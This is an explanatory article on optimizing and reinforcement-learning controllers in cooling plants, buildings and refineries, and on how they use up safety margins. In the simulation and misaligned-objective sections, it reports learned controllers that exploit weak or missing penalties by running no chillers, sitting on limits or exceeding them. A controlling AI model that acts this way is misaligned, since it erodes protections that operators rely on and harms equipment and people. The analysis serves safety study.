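# Efficiency-optimizing controllers and safety margins in data centers, power grids and process plants

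## Background: limits, margins and Rasmussen's model of drift

A supervisory controller is a program that runs above the basic automatic controls of a plant, a building or a power grid and chooses the values those controls should hold. Companies install these programs to save energy or raise output. Engineers give the program an objective, usually measured in money or energy, and a list of limits, and it searches for the settings that best meet the objective within those limits. Plants without an optimizer typically run some distance short of their limits, partly by choice and partly because nobody can control them closely enough to reduce the gap. Maintaining this distance costs money. A controller that closes it may be cutting waste or bringing the plant nearer to an accident, and the two can be hard to tell apart on a control-room screen.

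### Sensors, setpoints and the layers above them

Basic controllers form the lowest level of automation in a plant. Each compares a sensor's reading with a target value, the setpoint, and adjusts a valve, heater or fan to shrink the difference, called the error. Most are PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controllers, whose correction depends on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. A manipulated variable is anything the controller can adjust, and a controlled variable is anything it must hold steady or keep within limits.

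Chemical plants add further layers of control, ordered by speed. *Plantwide Control* (Skogestad, 2011) describes regulatory control that works in seconds, supervisory control in minutes, local optimization over about an hour, site-wide optimization over a day, and scheduling over weeks. Each layer calculates the setpoints for the layer below. Process engineers call the supervisory layer advanced process control (APC). It usually runs model predictive control (MPC), which predicts the plant's behavior some way ahead, calculates the best sequence of moves within the constraints, applies only the first move, and then repeats the calculation.

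Money enters one level up. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes the cost that the optimization layer minimizes, in dollars per second, as

J = p_F·F − p_P·P + p_Q·Q

where F is the feed, P the product and Q the energy, each multiplied by its price. In practice most plants have no automated layer for this. People do the economics by hand, or engineers build it into the control layer.

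Learned controllers fit into the same structure. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how a learned function can either supply setpoints in place of the optimizer or replace the predictive controller beneath it. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns from data or trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time, changes the method of solving the control problem more than the problem itself. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same problem, minimizing an economic cost subject to constraints.

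The formula for J leaves out a good deal. Skogestad excludes fixed and capital costs on the ground that operation does not affect them over the hour or so in question. That is reasonable for an hour, but if hard running shortens a machine's life by three years, J omits that loss too unless somebody adds a term for it. Robustness, meaning a control system's tolerance of errors in its own model, is also hard to price, and Skogestad sees this as a drawback of schemes that combine everything into one cost. Unpriced slack is room to move that appears neither as a cost in the objective nor as a constraint.

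### The ladder of limits

The word "limit" covers several levels, described here from least to most severe. The target is where operators want the plant to run. Next is the operating limit, which normal operation should stay within and which engineers often enter into the optimizer. Beyond that are the alarm, which alerts a person, and the trip, or interlock, at which an independent device shuts equipment down. The design limit is what the builder rated the equipment to withstand. Somewhere past it is the point of harm, where metal tears or people get hurt, though its exact location is usually unknown.

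Nuclear reactors have an unusually well-documented ladder of limits. In a pressurized-water reactor, a tank called the pressurizer holds water and steam and keeps the cooling water under pressure. Heaters boil some of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses steam to lower it. Most of the numbers below come from the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual. Pressures are in psig, pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

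| Pressure (psig) | What happens | Does it move with the operator's setpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal target | Yes |
| 2,260 to 2,310 | Spray valves go from shut to fully open | Yes |
| 2,335 | Two relief valves open | One is fixed; the other can move up |
| 2,385 | The reactor trips | No |
| 2,485 | Spring-loaded safety valves open | No |
| About 2,735 | Ceiling the safety valves must hold, 10 percent above design pressure | No |

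The last column matters most for what follows. The operator can use a knob to set the target anywhere from 1,700 to 2,500 psig. Suppose someone raises it by 50 psi, to 2,285. The sprays follow the target, so they now start at 2,310 and reach full flow at 2,360. The trip stays at 2,385, and the operator cannot block it. The distance from target to trip has fallen from 150 psi to 100 without anyone touching a protective device, and one relief valve now opens before the sprays reach full flow.

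*Technical specifications*, the section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on reactor licenses, requires a plant's operator to choose protective settings so that automatic action corrects a problem before the plant passes a safety limit. If the plant does pass one, the operator must shut the reactor down and cannot restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees.

Limits are labeled most strictly in nuclear reactors and more loosely in chemical plants. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, warns that badly designed tables of limits can leave readers unsure whether a number is a safe limit, an operating limit or an alarm point. *Don't let your safe operating limits leave you S.O.L*, from the consultancy exida, defines a safe operating limit as the point where staff stop troubleshooting and start a preset sequence that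 brings the process to a safe state. Companies count each crossing of such a limit as an early warning. An optimizer complicates this count because a plant can run just inside a limit for months without crossing it.

### Why an optimizer ends up on a limit

A constraint is active when the best operating point lies exactly on it, so that relaxing the constraint would improve the result. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, notes that which constraints are active depends on current disturbances, parameters and prices. In one of his case studies, a gas well feeds a separator, and the pressure at the well must stay above 170 bar because a lower pressure may damage the reservoir. An operator who wants maximum production can enter infinity as the desired valve opening. The control logic cuts the valve back when the well pressure falls to 170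 bar, and the valve cannot open past 100 percent, so these limits determine where the plant settles, rather than the requested opening.

Other optima lie inside the limits. Skogestad illustrates the difference with two runners. A sprinter runs flat out, which makes the problem constrained. A marathon runner who did so would collapse, so the best pace is below the runner's maximum and the problem is unconstrained. The marathon runner holds back because of a penalty that grows with effort. If the objective omits that penalty, the optimizer pushes to the limit, as it would for a sprint.

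A small example shows how much of the cost the controller's objective must include. Let x be the load on a machine, with a limit of 8. Each unit of load earns 10, and wear costs cx², so the controller maximizes 10x − cx². The slope of this expression, 10 − 2cx, is zero at x = 5/c.

| c, the price put on wear | Where the slope reaches zero | Where the controller settles | Multiplier of the limit |
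|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.625 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With no price on wear, the controller raises the load to the limit of 8. It does the same at a price of 0.5, because the calculated optimum, 10, is above the limit. The load falls below 8 only when the price exceeds 0.625. If the true cost of wear is c = 1 and the engineers enter 0.5, the controller therefore runs at the same load as if they had ignored wear. Running at 8 earns 80 − 64 = 16, while running at 5 would earn 50 − 25 = 25.

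The result depends on the limit. If the limit is 12 instead of 8, a price of 0.5 stops the controller at 10, which is below the limit but still twice the right load. In this example, setting the price too low always pushes the load up, but a near limit hides how strong that push is.

The last column of the table holds the Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ, which is the rate at which slightly relaxing the limit would improve the objective. Here it equals 10 − 16c while the limit is active. *Active Constraint Regions for Economically Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns* uses multipliers to find where a limit switches on or off. The constraint is written so that it is zero at the limit and negative inside it, and the switch occurs where the sum of the constraint and its multiplier is zero. In the machine example the constraint is x − 8. The sum is 2 at c = 0.5 and −3 at c = 1, and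 it crosses zero at c = 0.625.

Read from the other side, λ is the price of one unit of margin. Back-off is the distance that engineers deliberately keep between the average operating point and a limit, to absorb variation and error, and Skogestad gives its cost as

Loss = λ · back-off

At c = 0, running at 7 instead of 8 loses exactly 10. At c = 0.5, the formula predicts a loss of 2, but the true loss is 2.5 because the multiplier is exact only for small moves. Skogestad's own example is a car with its cruise control set to 75 km/h where the speed limit is 80. The back-off is 5 km/h, and he wants it as small as possible because the lost time can't be recovered. Accurate sensors and steadier control allow a smaller back-off.

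He also calls those 5 km/h a "safety margin", but they are back-off, the distance to a limit. The safety margin is the distance to harm, and a car does not crash on reaching 81 km/h. The multiplier measures how much performance is lost for each unit of back-off, and how much a manager would gain by getting the limit raised. It does not measure how much that back-off helps when something goes wrong.

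A change in prices can push a plant to its limits even if the controller and the limits stay the same. Skogestad explains that when customers will buy only a fixed amount, the best operation is usually a compromise between energy use and product recovery, inside the limits. When product prices are high enough, it is profitable to increase the feed until some unit reaches its capacity.

### Waste, variation and the unforeseen

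Much of the argument about optimizers depends on what the slack was for. Some slack is waste. For example, if an economic analysis of a plant shows that a bypass valve should always be closed, leaving it slightly open wastes money.

Some slack protects against sensor errors and changes in feed and weather. For a limit that must hold at all times, Skogestad sets the back-off to the sum of the measurement error and the control error. Engineers can therefore calculate how much of this slack they need, and can justify keeping less when control improves. The open bypass may also be slack of this kind. If the basic control layer uses the bypass valve to steady the plant, the valve must stay partly open so that it can move in both directions.

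The remaining slack protects against events that nobody has modeled, and no formula determines its size. In 1989, pressurizer safety valves lifted unexpectedly at two American nuclear plants, V. C. Summer and Surry 2. According to the NRC, the search for a cause turned to how technicians had set the valves. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, reasoned that a valve tested with steam against its seat could have a true setting as much as 4 to 8 percent higher than one tested with water there. On a nominal 2,485 psig, that is roughly 100 to 200 psi, about the same as the distance from the normal target to the trip. Records of everyday pressure fluctuations don't show such an error, because the safety valves normally stay shut.

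A chart shows all of this as one number, the gap between the reading and the limit. An optimizer with no other information treats the whole gap as waste.

Designers can supply this information, as Skogestad does for a cow barn. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million, and the cows fall sick above 3,000. One fan controls the air quality and, in cold weather, the temperature, with help from a heater. If the heater is at full power and the barn still cools to 0 °C, the controller slows the fan and lets carbon dioxide rise above 1,000. At 3,000 it speeds the fan up again and lets the temperature fall below 0 °C. Here too the controller uses up a margin, but the designer has decided beforehand when, why and how far it may do so.

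### Rasmussen's model

In the examples so far, an optimizer's calculations push the system toward its limit. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar push in organizations without an optimizer. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that major accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl happened because organizations had migrated toward them over time under pressure to be cost-effective, not because independent failures happened to coincide.

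Rasmussen pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of functionally acceptable performance. If people cross the last one irreversibly, an accident may follow. Rules and instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people try things out, and Rasmussen compares the resulting variation to the Brownian movements of gas molecules. Two gradients give this variation a direction. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and the staff's search for easier methods pushes it away from overload. Rasmussen writes that the result will "very likely" be a systematic migration toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns counter this migration only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

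In Rasmussen's account, redundant defenses make it hard to see that a plant is drifting toward a limit. A hazardous plant has several layers of protection, so a breach in one has no immediate visible effect. On the pressurizer ladder, for example, a relief valve that would stick makes no difference on a day when the sprays alone control the pressure. How close one person can safely go to the limit therefore depends on what other people have done to the other defenses, and nobody knows the state of them all. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where separate departments handling cargo, passengers, schedules and ship operation each made local savings. He concludes that where cost pressure dominates, layered defenses are likely to degenerate over time.

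Rasmussen preferred to make the boundaries explicit and visible and let people learn to cope near them, rather than widen the margins. He thought that people would adapt to added margin and use it up, and that the outcome could even be worse if the redesign also made the loss of control more abrupt. In his view, running close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that decays unpredictably. A process engineer who narrows the back-off from a well-understood limit could fairly cite him.

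The model is limited as evidence because Rasmussen drew it largely from accidents, and organizations that moved toward the boundary and then stopped do not appear in accident reports. He also gives no rate of migration and no way to measure the remaining distance to the boundary. The paper is best read as proposing a mechanism for how people behave, and whether it applies to machines is an open question.

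Two later writers explained how this drift can go unnoticed. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker traced how the interval for greasing one critical part of an airliner's tail grew from 300 flight hours to about 2,550 in small, locally sensible steps before the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000. He argued that each step brought a measurable saving, while the loss of safety was hard to measure. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook studied the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by American fighters over Iraq, and called the slow uncoupling of practice from written procedure "practical drift".

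### What would count as erosion

For a plant under an optimizing controller, "drift" can mean three changes, which need not occur together. Average operation may move toward the limit. The limit may move, either because people widen it (limit relaxation) or because operators who distrust the controller narrow the range it can use (clamping). The distance to harm may also shrink, regardless of the other two changes.

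Skogestad's car example shows that the back-off, the gap between the setpoint and the limit, can change independently of how close the car is to leaving the road. If the limit is 80 km/h and a steadier cruise control lets the driver raise the setpoint from 75 to 78, the back-off falls from 5 to 2, though the highest speed the car reaches may be no higher than before. If the authorities raise the limit to 90 and the driver chooses 85, the back-off is 5 again, but the car is traveling 10 km/h closer to the speed at which it would leave the road on a bend than it was at 75. If the tires wear smooth, that speed falls while the setpoint and the limit stay the same. A log of the journey would contain the setpoint and could easily contain the limit, but someone has to estimate the speed at which the car would leave the road.

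## Simulation experiments: what learned controllers do with weak penalties and with firm limits

In a simulation, researchers define the objective, the limits and the physics themselves, so they can remove a limit, retrain the controller and measure how much its behavior changes. Engineers in a working plant seldom know everything the controller's objective leaves out, or exactly where harm begins.

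### A cooling plant with no temperature limit

Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated cooling plant at the AI company DeepMind. Its chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool the water that carries heat out of a building. They usually use more energy than any other part of such a plant. At each step the controller earns the reward

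r = 1 / (W/α + 1)

where W is the power the plant draws and α is a scaling constant, about 1,000 kW for industrial chillers. The reward is 1 at zero power, 0.5 at 1,000 kW and 0.25 at 3,000 kW. Temperature does not appear in it.

In the simplest task, the controller chooses how many chillers to run and temperatures don't matter, so the best policy is to run none. In another easy task, it sets the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and the best policy is the highest setting. The team trained three standard RL algorithms on these tasks, three times each. All three learned to run no chillers, and they did so within about 100 training steps when the only choice was between zero and one. Two of the three also learned to choose the highest temperature setting.

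A harder task added limits. Choosing zero or three chillers ended the run, and the supply water had to stay within a temperature range. The best policy was now to run one or two chillers, depending on the weather, and only one of the three algorithms learned it.

The team gave the easy tasks obvious answers to check that the algorithms could find them. The results confirm that a learned controller will use up an unpenalized quantity completely when doing so saves energy, as the reward formula implies. The results reveal little about real buildings, where nobody leaves temperature out of the reward altogether. The cases that matter in practice are a limit with too weak a penalty and a less obvious quantity that nobody thought to include.

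Even the "hard" limit in these tasks works as a penalty, and its size depends on when the violation happens. A run lasts ten steps unless a violation ends it early, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A violation at the second step therefore forfeits eight steps of reward, while one at the last step forfeits little or nothing. If the designers had made the rewards negative, ending the run early would have reduced the total loss, and a controller could have scored higher by breaking the limit.

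### Four ways to state a limit

Let κ be the running cost at each step and v the amount by which the plant exceeds its limit. Designers of learned controllers can account for v in four main ways.

| Formulation | What the controller must do | What this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Minimize the expected sum of κ + w·v | Any violation that saves more than w per unit |
| Limit on the average | Minimize expected cost, with the average of v at most v̄ | A large violation, if the rest of the period is clean |
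| Limit on probability | Minimize expected cost, with P(v = 0 at every step) ≥ 1 − α | A violation of any size in a fraction α of runs |
| Filter on actions | Replace each proposed action with the nearest one for which a model predicts v = 0 | Violations that the model fails to predict |

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that researchers in chemical process control mostly handle constraints with penalties, even though constrained methods exist.

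Suppose that letting a server room run one degree warmer saves 5 an hour, and the designers penalize the controller 3 an hour for each degree above the limit. Each degree above the limit still yields a net gain of 2 an hour, so running four degrees over yields 8 an hour more than stopping at the limit. The controller stops only where the saving from one more degree drops below 3. If the penalty is 6, each degree over the limit loses 1 an hour, so the controller stops exactly at the limit. The threshold for the penalty here is 5, which is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price.

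Raising the penalty for exceeding a limit does not encourage a controller to keep a margin below it. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) trains a data-center controller with no temperature penalty within a band of 20 to 26 °C. A server room at 25.9 °C scores the same on temperature as one at 22 °C, and it scores better overall if it needs less cooling power.

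A limit on the average turns the task into what researchers call a constrained Markov decision process. The training program usually enforces it by adjusting the penalty weight itself, through the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average violation − v̄))

so the weight λ rises while violations exceed the allowance v̄ and falls when they drop below it. The constant η sets the speed. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) cautions that this gives only a statistical guarantee and does not rule out individual violations. An allowance of half a degree over a day, for example, permits one hour at 12 degrees over the limit and 23 hours at or below it.

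### How large the penalty has to be

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve penalty weights on a simulated house in Brussels with underfloor heating from a heat pump. The controllers had to keep the house within a comfort band, which narrowed when the family was at home. The paper compared MPC with two RL algorithms over three 14-day periods outside the summer.

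At the lowest penalty weights, never heating scored best on the controllers' objective. The house then accumulated 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour. This is an average of about 7 degrees outside the band over the whole fortnight. MPC and both learners all left the heating off at the lowest weights and began to heat at somewhat different weights, so the cause was the low penalty rather than anything specific to learning.

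At higher weights the results look quite different. The table compares the simulated house's default PI (proportional–integral) controller with MPC and with SAC, one of the two RL algorithms.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, "hard" limit (weight 1,000) | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
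| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |

With a weight of 2, both optimizing controllers used less energy than the ordinary one and also stayed closer to the comfort band. They did better partly because they received forecasts of when the band would narrow, while half of the ordinary controller's violation occurred in the two hours after a change. Still, the comparison suggests that not every saving comes from reducing a safety margin. The trade-off between energy and comfort appeared once the easy gains were gone. Between the middle weights and the hard limit, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour of violation rose about a hundredfold.

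The "hard" controllers violated the band too. A test could begin with the house outside it, and the house had no cooling. Because the allowance was zero, the learners' multiplier could only rise, and in all ten runs it reached the team's ceiling of 100, so in practice the hard limit was a very large penalty.

A penalty weight that is large enough in one building can be too small in another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested this in a competition simulator for heating and cooling commercial buildings, which scores comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions together. They ran MPC with a penalty and with a hard limit, using the same model and solver. On 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight, 10,000, beat the hard limit by 0.2 percent, but on 48 unseen buildings it scored 3.9 percent worse.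 The gap was 11.6 percent in Phoenix and zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore.

A weight of 3,000 did more damage. It saved 3 percent of energy and carbon on the training scenarios but multiplied the comfort loss by six there and by about 76 on the unseen buildings. The shadow price depends on the building and the climate, so a company that tunes a penalty at one site and installs the controller at others can unintentionally create weak limits.

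Chen and colleagues also argue for penalties, on the grounds that breaking a requirement is the right decision when it is worth less than the cost of meeting it. In such cases, a well-chosen penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28 percent in their rescored results. This reasoning suits a slightly stuffy office, where somebody can say what the discomfort is worth. It is harder to apply to a limit that protects equipment or people, because usually nobody knows how much harm crossing it would do.

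In their RL experiments, the competition's weight on comfort was nearly four times the shadow price, so violating the comfort requirement would not improve the overall score. A learner with that fixed penalty still failed to learn the requirement in 3 million training steps. The team guesses that using one reward for every room made it harder to learn which room was too cold. Learners whose penalty weight adapted during training ended with about one-thirteenth of the fixed-penalty learners' comfort loss, but there were only two runs of each, so the exact ratio is unreliable. A learned controller can therefore break a limit because doing so increases its reward or because it never learned to comply, and a temperature log would look much the same in both cases.

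### Allowances become targets

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that maximizes reward without the limit would exceed the average allowance, then every best policy within the limit uses the allowance exactly. In that case, an engineer who set the allowance as a worst case might wrongly expect the controller to stay well below it.

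The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the allowance is 10, and a cautious policy uses 6 of it and earns 100, while the best unlimited policy uses 26 and earns 140. A blend of 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second uses 4.8 + 5.2 = 10 and earns 80 + 28 = 108, so the cautious policy was not the best one available. The same argument applies to any policy that leaves some of the allowance unused. As with an active constraint in process control, the best policy operates at the limit, but here the limit is on the amount of violation.

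The theorem describes the optimum, but ordinary training often doesn't reach it. Fan and colleagues treat this as a defect, and their training method includes a term that pushes a policy toward the limit when it is safely inside. On a standard simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than rival methods and kept closer to the limit.

### Learned back-offs

Limits on the probability of a violation are closer to what a plant engineer means by a limit, provided the probability covers the whole run. If twelve intervals are independent and each has a 99 percent chance of compliance, the chance of complying throughout is only about 89 percent.

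*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) describes controllers trained for a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make a blue pigment. The controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate to maximize the final amount of pigment. Limits on nitrate and on the ratio of pigment to biomass apply throughout.

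The method first trains a controller against the plain limits and simulates it many times. The spread of those runs gives an initial back-off b, the distance between the average run and one near the bad end of the range. If g ≤ 0 is the original limit, the controller then trains against the tighter limit

g + b ≤ 0

and the program rescales b and retrains until a cautious estimate of the success rate matches the target. The team then checked the final controllers on 1,000 simulated runs.

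| Case | Target | Runs within limits, no back-off | Runs within limits, learned back-off | Final pigment, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167, 0.163 |
| Model learned from data | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171, 0.153 |

Without a back-off, the controller steered the average run so close to the limits that about half of the runs crossed one of them when the equations were known, and three-quarters did when the model came from data. Restoring the margin reduced pigment production by about 2 percent in the first case and about 10 percent in the second.

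The program searches for the smallest back-off that meets the target. It therefore keeps only the slack needed for variation in the model and removes the rest, including any that might have protected against events the model leaves out. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) address part of this problem in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*. They point out that RL exploits the mathematical form of its training model, and that earlier methods of this kind ignored differences between the model and the plant. Their method uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty, widens the back-off where that uncertainty is large, and penalizes the controller for entering regions where the model has little data. In simulation, the controller stayed within its limits with the required probability even when the model was wrong. The uncertainty estimate covers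 gaps in the data, but it would not reveal a badly calibrated safety valve.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) adds a final check that tests a trained policy on fresh runs and accepts it only if a pessimistic estimate of its violation rate is within the allowance. Otherwise, the check returns "unresolved".

### Filters on actions

A filter corrects the learned policy's actions before they reach the plant, without changing the policy itself. At the first evaluation in the Chen experiments, the filtered learner had about 1/150 of the comfort loss of the two learners with penalties, because the filter already contained a model of how each room responds. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in server cooling, where correcting the policy's actions greatly reduced thermal violations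 compared with penalties in the reward.

Filters also have weaknesses. With longer training, Chen and colleagues' filtered learner stayed within the comfort band but wasted more and more energy. They have not found the cause, but one possibility is that training credits the action the policy proposed, while the building receives the corrected one. A filter also depends on its model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a filter in two real buildings added a margin for prediction error for this reason.

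Most of the saving can depend on how cautious the filter is. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) used a model of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system to estimate how much energy small adjustments to water temperature and flow would have saved. The upper bound was 82.1 MWh a year, but conservative filters reduced the estimate to 13.4 MWh. More than half of the accepted adjustments left the supply temperature unchanged, and the average rise was 0.12 °C.

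Like a penalty, a filter does not preserve distance from the limit. A perfect filter with a limit of 26 °C keeps the room from reaching 27 °C but still lets it warm from 22 °C to 26 °C.

### What happens to attributes left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the general argument behind the chiller that never runs. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each one. The machine's objective also rises with each attribute it covers, but it covers fewer than L. The attributes compete for shared resources. This constraint is written as C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

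Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

The second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete objective eventually drives people's utility below any given level, provided the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough. It assumes that for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

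These assumptions do not fully hold in a plant with trips. A working trip puts a floor under the quantity it monitors. The first theorem still applies and predicts that an omitted quantity will end up at that floor, but the second matters much less because the floor is not arbitrarily low. A trip also halts production, so if the simulated plant includes trips and random disturbances, the controller's own objective rewards keeping some distance from the trip points.

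Competition for resources may also be absent at first. The house in Brussels began with a controller that wasted energy and missed the comfort band, and better control improved both energy use and comfort. The theorems describe the end point of optimization, and a real controller may start far from it.

However, trips cover only a few quantities. No interlock measures a bearing's remaining life or the spare capacity an operator might want next summer, so the only limit on using these up is failure.

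Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The second is for people to revise the objective at intervals as they see what is changing, which works in the model only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A controller that adjusts a chiller every five minutes can reach a new operating point within a day, while the extra wear on the compressor may take years to show.

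## Refineries: turning steadier control into operation nearer the limit

A refinery furnace heats oil on its way to a reactor. Hotter oil reacts better, but the furnace tubes can withstand only so much heat, so operators keep the outlet temperature some way below the maximum. Hans Eder, a consultant who spent more than 20 years at Exxon, uses this example in Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control* to explain why companies buy advanced process control. The less the temperature varies, the closer to the limit the furnace can run. Engineers call the method "squeeze and shift" because it reduces the variation and then moves the average toward the limit.

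Steadier operation can be profitable by itself, for example by reducing substandard product. But two employees of Matrikon, which sells software for monitoring controllers, write in *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008) that most of the value normally comes from running nearer the limit. Refineries usually buy the controller to use up slack, whereas the simulated learners described earlier did so because nothing in their reward discouraged it.

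### The arithmetic

Suppose that a variable's readings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. A reading x exceeds the limit when (x − mean)/σ is greater than (limit − mean)/σ. The left-hand side follows the same standard bell curve in every plant, so choosing how often readings may exceed the limit fixes the right-hand side at some number z. Rearranging gives

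mean = limit − z·σ

The back-off is therefore zσ, and it shrinks in proportion to the variation.

Let the limit be 100, and let readings exceed it 2.5 percent of the time, which makes z 1.96. With σ = 2, the average is 100 − 3.92 = 96.08. If a new controller halves σ to 1, operators can raise the average to 98.04 and still exceed the limit 2.5 percent of the time. Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, write the change as

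shift = (1 − σ_new/σ_old) · (limit − old mean)

which here is half of 3.92, or 1.96.

Now suppose a disturbance that does not appear in the past data raises the average by 3. In a separate case, a fault makes the average climb by 0.5 a minute.

| | Old controller | New controller, old average | New controller, new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 96.08 | 96.08 | 98.04 |
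| Normal exceedance | 2.5% | 0.004% | 2.5% |
| Exceedance after a disturbance of +3 | 32% | 18% | 85% |
| Minutes for the average to climb to the limit | 7.8 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

The same disturbance amounts to 1.5 standard deviations under the old controller and 3 under the new one, so two controllers that violate a limit equally often in normal operation do not necessarily protect equally well against a new kind of disturbance. The middle column shows that steadier control alone would have made the plant safer. The shift toward the limit removes that improvement and some of the original protection, while the monthly count of violations stays the same.

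How much this matters depends on where harm begins, which the formula does not include. If harm begins at 110, the climb takes 27.8 minutes from the old average and 23.9 from the new one. If it begins at 102, the times are 11.8 and 7.9 minutes, so the shift cuts the time to respond by a third.

### When better control makes up for the lost distance

The table assumes that the disturbance affects both controllers equally, which puts the better one at a disadvantage. If the new controller cancels half of the +3 disturbance, the average rises only to 99.54 and exceedance is 32 percent, the same as before the project. If it also halves the rate of climb, operators again have 7.8 minutes. The shift therefore doesn't weaken protection if the controller reduces unfamiliar disturbances as much as it reduced everyday ones.

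Better control can also prevent some upsets from starting. In Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control*, Lew Gordon of the automation company Invensys says it reduces the disturbances that pass between units and the oscillation that wears machinery and causes thermal stress. He concedes that these benefits are usually hard to quantify and prove.

Better control does not correct sensor errors. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees too low, the controller holds the reading at 98.04 while the true temperature is 101.04. *Economic process control* (Skogestad and Kaistha, 2019) gives the example of a product that must be at least 95 percent pure. The setpoint is 98 percent because the back-off includes 1 percentage point for measurement error and 2 for imperfect control, and better control can reduce only the second part.

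They add that if the product goes into a large mixing tank, the setpoint can fall to 96 percent, because the variations average out there. Averaging works for purity, but running a furnace cooler for a while does not repair a tube that has overheated.

A controller may also be less able to respond near a limit. Gordon warns that the process may react more strongly and less predictably there, while valves may have less room to move. According to Oil & Gas Journal, advanced control moves variation from the important variables to the ones the controller adjusts. A steadier furnace temperature may require a less steady fuel flow, and the equipment supplying the fuel also has limits.

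### A learned controller in Utah

Big West Oil's refinery in Utah shows both benefits. Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of the vendor Imubit describe it in the trade magazine PTQ (2025). Imubit trained a neural network on historical data to simulate each process, then used RL to train a controller in the simulation, within limits that users set.

One controller runs an undersized debutanizer, a type of distillation tower. The tower had operated almost constantly near or beyond its flood point, where liquid stops draining properly. It flooded unpredictably, and operators often made adjustments afterward. Once the controller began adjusting two temperature-related settings together, separation improved within a day or two, and throughput rose by 2 percent. The tower had little slack and had been poorly controlled, so steadier operation both increased production and reduced trouble.

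The diesel unit is a clearer case of squeeze and shift. Diesel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapor can ignite, must be above a specified minimum. Big West kept it 5 to 10 °F above that minimum because the tower often flooded and the measurements varied. Imubit added a controller and a continuous estimate of the flash point, calculated from other readings. Variability fell, and the operations team, rather than the learned controller, then lowered the target step by step, reducing the margin by about 4 to 5 °F.

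In an earlier account, Allison Buenemann, a marketing manager at Imubit, reports a smaller change, from a buffer of 5 degrees to 3. She also writes that the laboratory had tested the diesel only three or four times a day, so a continuous estimate gave operators more timely information. But the estimate can be wrong. In another unit at the refinery, the initial gain in yield slowed after the feed changed, and the team had to retrain the controller's model. If a change of feed upset the flash estimate in a similar way, the smaller buffer would leave less room for error until the next laboratory result. The likely loss would be unsalable diesel, which is much less serious than a ruptured furnace tube.

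### Estimating the benefit before a project

To justify a project, engineers first collect data from a period of normal operation. They estimate how much the new controller will reduce the variation, calculate the new average, and use a process model to work out the resulting changes in product, feed and energy. They then use prices to convert these changes into a monetary value.

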